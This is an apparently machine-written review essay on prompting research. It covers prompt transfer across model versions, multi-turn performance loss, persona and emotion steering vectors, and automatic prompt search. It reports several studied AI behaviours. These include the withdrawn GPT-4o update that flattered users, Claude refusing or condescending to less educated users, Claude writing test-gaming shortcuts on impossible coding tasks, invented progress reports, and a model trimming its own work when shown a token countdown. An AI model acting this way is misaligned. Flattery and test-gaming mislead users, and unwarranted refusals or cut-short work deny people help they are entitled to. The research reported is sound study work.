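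Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points after the prompting lesson, or just under one extra problem out of eight, and by 1.1 points in the control group. With so few students, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Confidence in prompting rose by 35.4 points after the prompting lesson, significantly more than the 21.9 points in the control group, whose lesson didn't cover prompting. Since the control group's scores barely changed, confidence after a course is evidently a poor guide to how much people have learned.

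Other studies report larger or clearer gains but measure something different. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) found that people wrote more successful prompts and had better conversations after training, with no detectable difference between the three sets of guidelines taught. The study compared people before and after the training, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

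In *Prompt Coach* (2026), an AI tutor improved the prompts that professional software developers wrote. A model with the same set-up as the tutor's evaluator graded those prompts, so the developers may partly have learned to write prompts that this evaluator scores highly. A better test would grade the resulting code.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews a trial in which 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering. On a later test without AI, students who had used AI with a structured prompting framework scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than students who had only lecture slides, while those who had used AI without the framework scored only 0.09 higher. The effect is large, but it concerns what the students remembered, not the quality of what the model wrote for them.

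### Prompting skill or knowledge of the subject?

The lesson that Tran and colleagues tested covered programming ideas as well as prompting. Students learned to think about special cases, such as an empty list, and to distinguish filtering a list from transforming each item in it. These ideas would also help someone explain a task to a human programmer, so much of what looks like skill with prompts may be knowledge of the subject.

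A prompt expert who has never read a contract may write a well-organised request for a summary of a consulting agreement. A lawyer who has never read a prompting guide is more likely to ask which provision controls when the agreement and an exhibit conflict, and a model that answers that question will produce a more useful summary.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to measure this in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, which is different from being able to program. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can tell the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must follow and spot the case it gets wrong.

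The strictest measure of success required evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Novices met it in 15% of sessions, while users with at least intermediate knowledge met it in 28% to 33%. Most of the gain was between novice and intermediate. A professional background in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

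The expertise rating can't separate knowledge of the subject from skill at prompting. Claude based it partly on how precisely users gave directions, so someone who knew the subject but wrote vaguely would have received a low rating. Claude also considered whether the user or Claude was correcting the other, which may depend on how well the session was going. The comparison with professional background is more convincing because it doesn't depend on these judgements, though Claude also had to infer people's jobs from the sessions.

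Researchers could separate the user's effect from the model's by replaying prompts, as Jahani and colleagues did. They could ask specialists and beginners to write an opening prompt for the same job, then run all the prompts on one model with no follow-up. The difference in the quality of the results would show how much the specialists' knowledge had improved the request. Giving half of each group a prompting lesson first would show what the lesson added. The researchers could then let everyone continue the conversation and see how much the gap changed.

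That last step could matter a great deal. When Claude Code sessions ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, users rated as experts still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without any code, while other users abandoned 5% to 7%. To rescue a session, the user often has to notice what the agent has misunderstood, and she can't put that in the opening prompt because the mistake hasn't happened yet.

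## Does a prompt keep working when the model behind it changes?

Claim (c) of the fixed-model assumption is that a prompt that suits one model suits the next. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested this by sending identical prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In one test, they asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, which is close to chance, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

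### What the prime-number test measured

The first version of the paper used 500 numbers, all of them prime, and found a much bigger fall in accuracy. Confino (2023) reported it as 98% to 2% in the *Fortune* article *Over just a few months*. But a model can score 100% on such a test by calling every number prime, or 0% by calling every number composite (not prime), without doing any mathematics.

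The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection within weeks, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They tested both versions on 500 composite numbers. The March version classified almost all of them as prime, and the June version classified almost all of them as composite. They concluded that GPT-4's guess had changed and that there was no evidence it had lost ability.

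The revised paper adds 500 composites to the primes. These are the results of all the tests, as the percentage of correct answers:

| Numbers tested | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 98 | 2 |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Those 500 composites alone | about 70 | nearly 100 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's 500 composites | very low | very high |

The March figure in the third row follows from those in the first two. If the March version got 98% of the primes and 84% of all the numbers right, it must have got 2 × 84 − 98, or 70%, of the composites right. Someone who had tested only composites would have reported that GPT-4 was improving.

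The 70% also suggests that the March version wasn't purely guessing. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. Someone who checked only the last digit, calling those numbers composite and the rest prime, would score about 84% on the full test, the same as GPT-4. The match could be a coincidence, but the replies that Chen and colleagues print also fit this shortcut. The March version correctly rejected 16450 and 9175 as primes, then wrongly wrote that 4323 isn't divisible by 3. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30 to prevent such shortcuts, which would explain why the March version did so badly on their test.

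It used the shortcut mainly when it wrote out its steps. Without the step-by-step instruction, it scored 59.6%. The June version scored 51.0% without the instruction and 51.1% with it, because it ignored the instruction and gave replies averaging four characters.

The June version's behaviour had clearly changed, but that doesn't show it had lost the ability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model gets its abilities from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for an update, and that the cheaper fine-tuning that follows can bring abilities out or suppress them. That makes a loss unlikely but doesn't rule it out, since fine-tuning can also destroy a skill. For example, the small transformer could no longer sort digits upwards after it learned to sort them downwards. Finding a prompt that made the June version write out its steps, then scoring its answers, would have settled the question.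 In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor said that eliciting the ability took slightly different prompts, but their article doesn't report a test of one.

The evidence from programming is better. Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4's answers to 50 easy problems straight to an automatic judge, and the share that passed fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had put marks around its code that make it display neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. With the marks removed, 70% of its answers passed. The update had probably made GPT-4 better at these problems while breaking any software that ran its replies directly.

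When a prompt that worked in March fails in June, the model may have lost an ability or changed its behaviour. The difference may not matter much to the user at first, but it matters when she decides what to do next, because a new prompt can fix only changed behaviour.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT without announcing it beforehand. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

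The users' prompts hadn't caused this. OpenAI had changed the rewards it used in training, partly by adding one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that several changes, each beneficial on its own as far as it could tell, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. The model did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy.

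If the office manager had asked ChatGPT what it thought of her draft letter to the supplier on Thursday morning and again on Saturday, the second answer might have been much warmer. She could easily have attributed the difference to her edits. OpenAI reports that the new system prompt mitigated much of the problem, so she could perhaps have partly offset the new weights by adding text to her prompt, but she would have had to know that the model had changed.

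### What can change under the same prompt

In the GPT-4o episode, both the weights and the system prompt changed. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, all under the same name. Developers can usually avoid such surprises by requesting a dated version of a model, but only until the provider retires it. According to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice of a retirement, and OpenAI promises six months for most of its generally available models.

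Providers often change the system prompt when they release a new model. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts Anthropic published for its Claude chat app with Opus 4.6 and, ten weeks later, Opus 4.7. The later prompt tells Claude to answer concisely and to make a reasonable attempt when minor details are missing, instead of asking about them first. It no longer tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", presumably because the new model had stopped overusing them. Someone who typed the same request into the app before and after the release was therefore testing a different system prompt as well as a different model. Willison adds that Anthropic is the only major developer to publish these prompts, but that it leaves out the tool descriptions.

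The provider's software may also arrange the same text differently or use different default settings. With GPT-6.2, a developer's top-level instructions go after the user's input, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*. Switching to that model can therefore change the order of the context even if the developer doesn't edit the prompt.

A different model may also answer the prompt. Routing software may send easy questions to a cheaper model, or fall back to a second model when the first is unavailable. If the switch happens during a conversation, some of the earlier work may also be lost. OpenAI's software drops the reasoning from earlier turns after certain model changes, including downgrades, and OpenAI warns that this can make answers worse. Apps also have their own fallbacks, which can be cruder. Kim found a breed-identification app that answered "Golden Retriever" for every animal after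 the provider retired the app's model.

Finally, answers can vary between runs even at temperature 0, as they did in the Wharton tests. Providers' computers process many requests together, and the grouping can affect the order in which they add numbers. Because the computers round as they add, a different order can produce a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer.

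Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about 1,500 survey questions and found that 27% of the answers changed between the March and June versions. Most of that change came from the update, since two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% of the answers in March and 7.0% in June.

### Measuring how well prompts transfer

The best recent test of prompts across versions concerns a rather dull job, grading from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a search query. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept two prompts fixed and changed the model. The first, UMBRELA, asks for a grade and explains how to reach it. The second, EXAM, has the model rate how well the passage answers a list of questions, and software turns the ratings into a grade. These are the percentages of grades that exactly matched a human's, on two sets of queries:

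| Prompt | Queries | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA | 2019 | 55.8 | 35.6 |
| UMBRELA | 2020 | 60.3 | 38.7 |
| EXAM | 2019 | 39.0 | 45.1 |
| EXAM | 2020 | 50.4 | 51.4 |

UMBRELA was a better prompt than EXAM for the old model, but EXAM was better for its successor. This is a direct counterexample to claim (c).

But GPT-5 mini wasn't much worse than GPT-4o mini at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. With UMBRELA, its grades correlated with the human grades at 0.56 on the 2019 queries and 0.54 on the 2020 queries, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 for GPT-4o mini. A consistently harsh grader can have a high correlation and still match few grades exactly. Explaining each grade more clearly might therefore have recovered much of the loss, but the researchers didn't try rewriting the prompts.

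With UMBRELA, 28.0% of the grades went from right to wrong when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the grades that GPT-4o mini had got right, but the number of correct grades fell by more than a third, so it must be a share of all the grades. On that reading, GPT-5 mini got nearly half of GPT-4o mini's correct grades wrong. Smaller updates caused fewer of these errors. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, released within months of each other, 2.3% of the grades went from right to wrong.

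An update can also make individual answers worse while the average improves. In an example from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 named the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that software could use to decide when to send a question back to the old model. Some signs helped with some kinds of task, but none worked for every kind.

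For a working product, the losses may be smaller and easier to repair. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool whose prompts passed all of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. After the company rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The original scores may overstate the loss, because the developers had adjusted the old prompts until they passed those tests on the old model. But some failures occurred because GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less. When someone asked for a figure "over time", for example, it no longer sorted the results by date unless told to.

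In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used software to search for good chess-puzzle prompts for models from different companies, then tried each model's best prompt on the others. Of 49 transfers, 31 raised the score compared with a plain one-line instruction, 16 lowered it and 2 made no difference. The prompt found for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite raised that model's score by more than 7 points, the largest gain any prompt gave its own model, but it lowered the scores of five of the seven other models.

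A less impressive prompt transferred better. It came from Jev 1.13, a weak player that picks from a list of legal moves, and it improved all seven other models. The smallest gain was 0.18 percentage points, or one puzzle out of 559, but DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% it averaged with the best of the search methods run on DeepSeek itself. So a prompt tuned on a model may not be the best one available for it.

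Results on other tasks are similarly mixed. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and occasionally made them perform worse. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), models judged whether one statement follows from another, and prompts tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy by an average of 1.4 points.

Some kinds of instruction may transfer to a new model better than others. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that instructions about meaning transferred reliably, while those that enforced an output format needed adapting. If so, the office manager could more safely keep "flag any conflict between the agreement and its exhibits" than rules about the layout of a table.

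### When a correction overshoots

Many lines in an old prompt were written to correct a habit of an older model. If a newer model doesn't have that habit, keeping the line can make the results worse.

Suppose a model writes 600-word summaries and the office manager wants 300 words. She adds "be concise", which halves the length. Her firm then switches to a model that writes 350 words by default. If the instruction still halves the length, she gets 175 words, and the summary may leave out the conflict over rate rises. "Be concise" means "shorter than you would otherwise write", so its effect depends on the model's default length. "About 300 words" would still have worked after the switch because it specifies the length she wants.

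OpenAI advises developers to revisit instructions like "be concise" when they move to GPT-6.2 Astra, because it is more concise by default than earlier models. Settings carried over from an older model can also make answers shorter than intended. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* warns that the "low" setting for length produces shorter answers on GPT-5.5 than it did on GPT-5.4.

That guide tells developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new family of models rather than "a drop-in replacement". It advises them to start with the smallest prompt that still does what the product requires, then adjust the effort setting, length, tool descriptions and output format while testing on representative examples. This advice fits Anthropic's experience with Claude Code's shorter system prompt, and Khan's with the strict rules that helped GPT-4o but not GPT-5. But the guide doesn't measure how much developers gain by starting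 over.

A new model doesn't always need less instruction than the last. The search company had to make its prompts longer and more explicit for GPT-4.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, so OpenAI suggests adding text that tells it to carry on. Newer models aren't always more concise, either. Anthropic added its request for shorter answers with Opus 4.7, the newer model.

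A developer who changes models therefore needs to compare the old prompt's results on both models, then compare the old prompt with a short new one on the new model. Few developers seem to do either. Kim examined 5,139 public code changes that appeared to replace a retired model. Only 8% mentioned changing a prompt, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or tests. Some developers may have done these things later or without recording them, but most of the changes just replaced the old model's name with a new one.

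## Can the model's disposition change its work when the task stays the same?

The narrower form of claim (b) is that only the specification matters, all else being equal. Experiments can test this by keeping the task the same and changing something else in the context. That change may affect the model's disposition, such as how soon it commits to an answer, how readily it agrees with the user and when it stops. "Disposition" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply that a model feels or wants anything.

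### One request in several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a model all of a task's requirements at once with spreading them over several messages. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. In the split version, the first message asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and each later message adds a fact. If the melting comes last, a model that answers as soon as it can will say 3 hours and then have to abandon that answer.

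The researchers split 600 instructions from six tasks in this way and gave them to 15 models, with ten runs of each. GPT-4o-mini played the user. In a third condition, the model received the same pieces as a list in a single message. These are GPT-4.1's scores out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces in several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
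| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Giving commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing data in a sentence | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models and tasks, spreading the pieces over several messages cut scores by an average of 39%. (This is a relative loss, so GPT-4.1's fall from 93.0 to 46.0 counts as 51%.) Putting all the pieces in one message cut scores by only about 5%, so the splitting and rephrasing explain little of the loss. The comparison also favored the multi-message format, because a conversation ended as soon as an answer was right, which could give the models several attempts.

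In both versions, the model has the whole specification by the last message, and a careful reader would understand the same task from either one. This is strong evidence against the narrower form of (b).

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into lower aptitude and lower reliability. They ran each instruction ten times, and defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the model's scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the pieces of an instruction came in several messages, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%.

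Aptitude and unreliability overlap more than their names suggest, because four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong. Suppose a model's chance of completing an instruction falls from 100% to 70%. Ten runs will almost always include at least two successes, which is enough for an aptitude of 100. They will usually also include at least two failures, which raises unreliability from 0 to 100. The split between the two measures shows that the models could still complete most of the tasks, but not that they had become more random in any way beyond failing more often.

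Newer models have the same problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put the pieces in a logical order, but GPT-5.2's average over four tasks still fell from about 91% to 48.5%, and a reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

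*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Average losses ranged from about 14 to 22 points when the instruction was split into pieces, and models that did better with the whole instruction weren't reliably better at handling the pieces. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found losses in question answering too, with and without a search for relevant documents.

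But the size of the effect depends on the task. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether models could still use evidence from a user's past records as the conversation's state changed. GPT-5 was nearly stable, while several open models got much worse.

All of this work relies on simulated users, which can make the model's task look easier or harder than it would be with real people. Real people change their minds, which probably makes the task harder. But a real person who reads "3 hours" may also object straight away, whereas the simulated user just supplies the next fact.

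### What goes wrong in the conversation?

Laban and colleagues identified several habits in the conversations that seemed to make the models' work worse. The models answered too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those answers. They also paid too little attention to the middle messages and wrote long replies that introduced more assumptions.

Li and colleagues tested how much the earlier replies matter. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average. Placeholders matching the original replies in length worked as well as short ones, so the gain didn't come from shortening the conversation.

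That is a small part of the 14 to 22 point loss, so a model's own mistakes can't fully explain it. But larger effects may cancel out in the average, since earlier replies can contain useful work as well as bad guesses. Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations with clear losses and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of those conversations, at least one replacement improved the result.

Each conversation got about six such replays, so some would have improved by luck. To check for this, the researchers replayed some of the Qwen3-14B conversations without editing them, and the edited versions improved more. A single bad reply can therefore matter, but most replies don't.

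Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between what users mean and what models infer. A model that lacks details falls back on what an average user would want, and they argue that neither a larger model nor better training can fix this. They instead use a second model to rewrite the conversation as one complete request, which raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6%. Summarising the conversation or storing facts from it helped GPT-4o-mini far less than rewriting did.

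The remedy is more convincing than the argument. Training can't recover a detail the user never supplies, just as no model could have summarised the missing Exhibit B, but in these experiments the user has supplied every detail by the end. The models do well when the same details arrive in a list. The rewriting model also worked from the conversation, with a few general rules drawn from earlier examples, so the conversation must have contained the necessary information.

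Training can remove most of the loss, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on school mathematics. They first taught the models to wait or ask when details were missing. They then gave one copy of each model the pieces in a list and another copy the pieces over several messages, and trained the second copy to bring its probabilities closer to the first's. Afterwards, the models reached 92–100% of their original single-message performance.

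Because each model was its own teacher, this can hardly have taught it much new mathematics. Chen, Wu and Leskovec reasonably conclude that the problem was "behavioral rather than capability-bound". In other words, the models had the ability, but their disposition to answer early kept them from showing it.

### Who seems to be asking?

A description of the user can also change a model's answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions and sent them to GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. They used 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 about school science.

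All three models did significantly worse on the misconceptions with biographies of less educated people or non-native speakers than with no biography. The effect on science questions was smaller, and for GPT-4 with less educated users it could have been chance. The largest drops came when the person was both less educated and a non-native speaker.

Part of Claude's loss came from refusing to answer. It refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Sometimes it told the user that the question seemed to be outside their experience, although it answered the same question correctly for other people. Claude did better with a biography than without one when the user was a highly educated American man or a highly educated Chinese man or woman.

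Multiple-choice questions make this a fairly clean test of (b), because the correct option is the same for everyone. With open questions, a model might sensibly have given a less educated person a simpler explanation. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings is partly responsible, because people who know less about a topic may reward answers that confirm their mistakes, but their experiment didn't test this.

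The biographies were often caricatures, and few people tell a model their life story before asking an exam question. All three models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current models treat different users. The set-up may be more realistic now, because chat products can store details about a user and use them in later conversations.

Users' opinions can have a similar effect. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues review earlier experiments in which models copied users' mistakes, repeated their political views and, when a user questioned a correct answer, admitted to errors they hadn't made.

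Suppose the office manager asks which provision controls rate rises, section 4.6 or the note in Exhibit B. The correct reply is that the agreement doesn't specify. If she adds "I assume it's the 5% cap", the correct reply doesn't change, but a sycophantic model is more likely to confirm her assumption. She can avoid this by leaving out her opinion, provided she realises that it can affect the answer. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 showed that training can also make a model more sycophantic while users' prompts stay the same.

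### Finding a disposition inside the model

Researchers have looked for the internal differences behind such behaviour. At each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. To find a direction associated with a trait, researchers collect activations while the model shows the trait and while it doesn't, then subtract the averages:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

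They can then add some of this direction while the model writes, which they call steering:

new activations = old activations + α × v

A positive α pushes the model towards the trait and a negative α pushes it away, while the text in the context stays the same. If the output changes in the expected way, the direction helps cause the behaviour and isn't just correlated with it.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applies this method to two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Steering with the sycophancy vector caused them to flatter users, and the hallucination vector caused them to invent facts. System prompts that encouraged a trait also activated its vector before the model began its reply. So prompts and steering seem to act partly through the same internal differences.

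Anthropic also measured general ability using MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects. When fine-tuning had given a model an unwanted trait, subtracting the trait's vector reduced the trait but could also lower the MMLU score. Adding the vector during fine-tuning worked better. Training then no longer had to change the weights in that direction to fit the data, and the models showed less of the trait with little or no loss on MMLU.

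In the fine-tuning experiments, training on wrong answers to mathematics problems also made models more sycophantic, more likely to invent facts and more likely to express malicious views, even though nobody had prompted them to do so.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader direction in the activations of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer questions normally and in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard. The axis is the model's average activation when answering normally minus its average across the roles. Steering a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to claim a human name and past. Steering it further often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

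Ordinary conversation moved the models along the axis too. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Models that had drifted were more likely to answer a harmful request.

To limit the drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis and moved the activations back whenever they fell below it. This cut harmful replies to prompts designed to provoke them by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The test results are good evidence that holding a model near its usual manner does little harm to its work. They don't show whether drift makes the work worse, because the ordinary test questions gave the models little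 reason to drift.

Such directions can have more than one use. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) took vectors from models playing roles and used them to reduce sycophancy, measured by how strongly the model preferred the answer that agreed with the user. These vectors worked about as well as one built from examples of sycophancy. The experiment also included random vectors for comparison, which is useful because any large enough vector will change a model's output somehow.

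### Emotion vectors

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods to a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Anthropic researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns also common in neutral text.

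The resulting vectors responded to meaning as well as to particular words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol, the vector for "afraid" became more active as the stated dose rose to dangerous levels, even though nothing else in the message changed.

The experiment closest to everyday work used programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, Claude had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. It noticed that all the test cases shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. According to Anthropic's research summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), steering with the "desperate" vector made such cheating more common, while steering with the "calm" vector made it less common. With the "desperate" vector, the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed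 composed even as the cheating increased.

This concerns the quality of the work, since a program that passes its tests without solving the problem is a bad program. But the tasks were impossible by design, so the results show how steering changes what Claude does when it can't succeed, not whether a "calm" Claude would write better code on tasks it can solve.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply subjective experience. The vectors mostly track emotions relevant to the current passage, including those of characters in a story. The researchers didn't find a lasting emotional state.

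Others doubt that even the cautious term fits. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the findings with emotions in animals and people, which reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation. It concludes that the evidence for anything similar in Claude is partial and mixed.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that simple averages of word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear near each other, could also identify the emotion in a text. They could do so even after the researchers removed every text that named the emotion or used a synonym. Being able to read an emotion from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary. This objection doesn't apply to the steering results, which show that the steering vectors affect behaviour whatever they represent.

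Evidence about performance on ordinary tasks is thinner. Sun, Li and colleagues report in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) that some emotions improved models' abilities, but that strengthening an emotion didn't always strengthen its effect. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering changed behaviour in all nine small models tested, though this doesn't necessarily mean that the quality of their work changed.

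A drop in quality can also be a side effect of steering. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, while steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. The steering may have damaged the model's computation, so we can't conclude from this result that anger makes a model write badly.

### Two observations about Claude Fable 5

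Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, describes a related behaviour. In very long sessions, the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to hand over a summary, or trims its own work. This happens most often when the software around the model displays a countdown of the tokens remaining. The guide advises developers to hide the countdown or, if they can't, to tell the model that it has "ample context remaining" and should continue.

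The guide also reports that Fable 5 tends to do better when the prompt gives the reason for a request. It recommends stating the larger task, who it's for and what the result will enable them to do.

These are a developer's observations, and the guide gives no success rates or comparisons for either. They also differ in how relevant they are to (b). The reason for a request often changes what a good answer would contain. If the office manager explains that the director will use the summary to decide whether to renew the contract, the notice deadline becomes more important, so her explanation has improved the specification.

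A countdown of the remaining space is different when plenty is left, because it doesn't change what the user wants. It does give the model real information, and cutting work short is sensible when space is about to run out, but models shouldn't do it too soon.

In the emotion research, the "desperate" vector became active in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the model noticed that it was using up its tokens during a coding session. Sonnet 4.5 is a different model from the one discussed here, and the vector's activity in one session doesn't show that it causes a model to trim its work.

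### Is disposition just more context?

Except for steering and training, every influence described here reaches the model as text. A defender of the fixed-model assumption can therefore reply that prompts also set disposition, and that someone who writes good prompts will set it well.

Experiments on the assistant axis give some evidence that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message, with little sign of a disposition carried over from earlier turns. The content of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply.

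But the reply defends (b) only by changing its meaning. A countdown, a biography and the timing of a user's messages don't describe what the user wants. If "the prompt" includes everything in the context, then (b) means little more than that a model's output depends on its input. That is true of any function, and it gives the user no reason to look for the fault in her request.

Whether the reply is useful in practice depends partly on whether users know about these cues, and often they don't. Someone who adds requirements one at a time probably doesn't suspect that doing so could halve her chance of getting a correct database query. The harness may also show the model a countdown that she never sees. Users can't write a prompt to counteract a cue they haven't noticed, though guides such as Anthropic's can tell them what to look for.

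Laban and colleagues tested whether repeating the requirements could reverse the effect. Adding a final message that restated all of them raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when the requirements came in a single message at the start. Repeating them throughout the conversation raised it only to 65.3%. Restating the task in the same conversation therefore recovered about half of the loss at best.

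A new conversation containing the complete list would recover nearly all of it. The Decoder reports that the researchers advise this when a conversation goes wrong, after asking the model to summarise the requests so far. The best remedy here is to remove text from the context, which is easy to overlook if you think of improving a prompt as adding to it.

Instructions seem to work better on some of Fable 5's other habits. Late in a long session, the model sometimes says what it will do next and then stops without doing it, and Anthropic says that replying "continue" is enough to get it going again. In Anthropic's tests, telling the model to check every progress claim against actual results nearly eliminated invented progress reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

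Training can shift the same dispositions further, and users don't need to know about the cue. The models that Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained recovered 75–100% of the performance they had lost in conversation. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, reduced a similar loss by training models to keep a short running record of the conversation. Even when given the full conversation, these models did better than models trained on full conversations, so at least part of the benefit came from the changed weights.

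These figures don't come from a direct comparison of training and prompting on the same models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec did include a system-prompt rule to wait until all the information had arrived, and they argue that prompting often fails to overturn an ingrained habit. But their models were small, and most were at least a year old. A current flagship model might follow such a rule much more reliably, and one sentence in the system prompt could then achieve much of what they achieved through training.

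## How far does the best prompt get, compared with training, computing and tools?

A fair comparison between prompting and other methods needs a very good prompt, because almost any method beats a bad one. Software can now write prompts, test them and keep the best, so people don't have to find a good one by hand.

### Letting software write the prompt

A prompt-search program needs tasks it can score, the model the prompts are for, and a language model to write new prompts. The Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE, established the basic method in 2022. It gives a language model some solved examples, prompts it for instructions that would produce those answers, scores each suggestion on other examples and keeps the best one. APE can also rewrite its best prompts, but Chen (2026) points out in *Simplicity Goes Far* that this stops helping after a few rounds and is off by default. OPRO, from 2023,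 relies on revision. It gives the language model a list of earlier prompts with their scores, requests a better one, adds that to the list and repeats.

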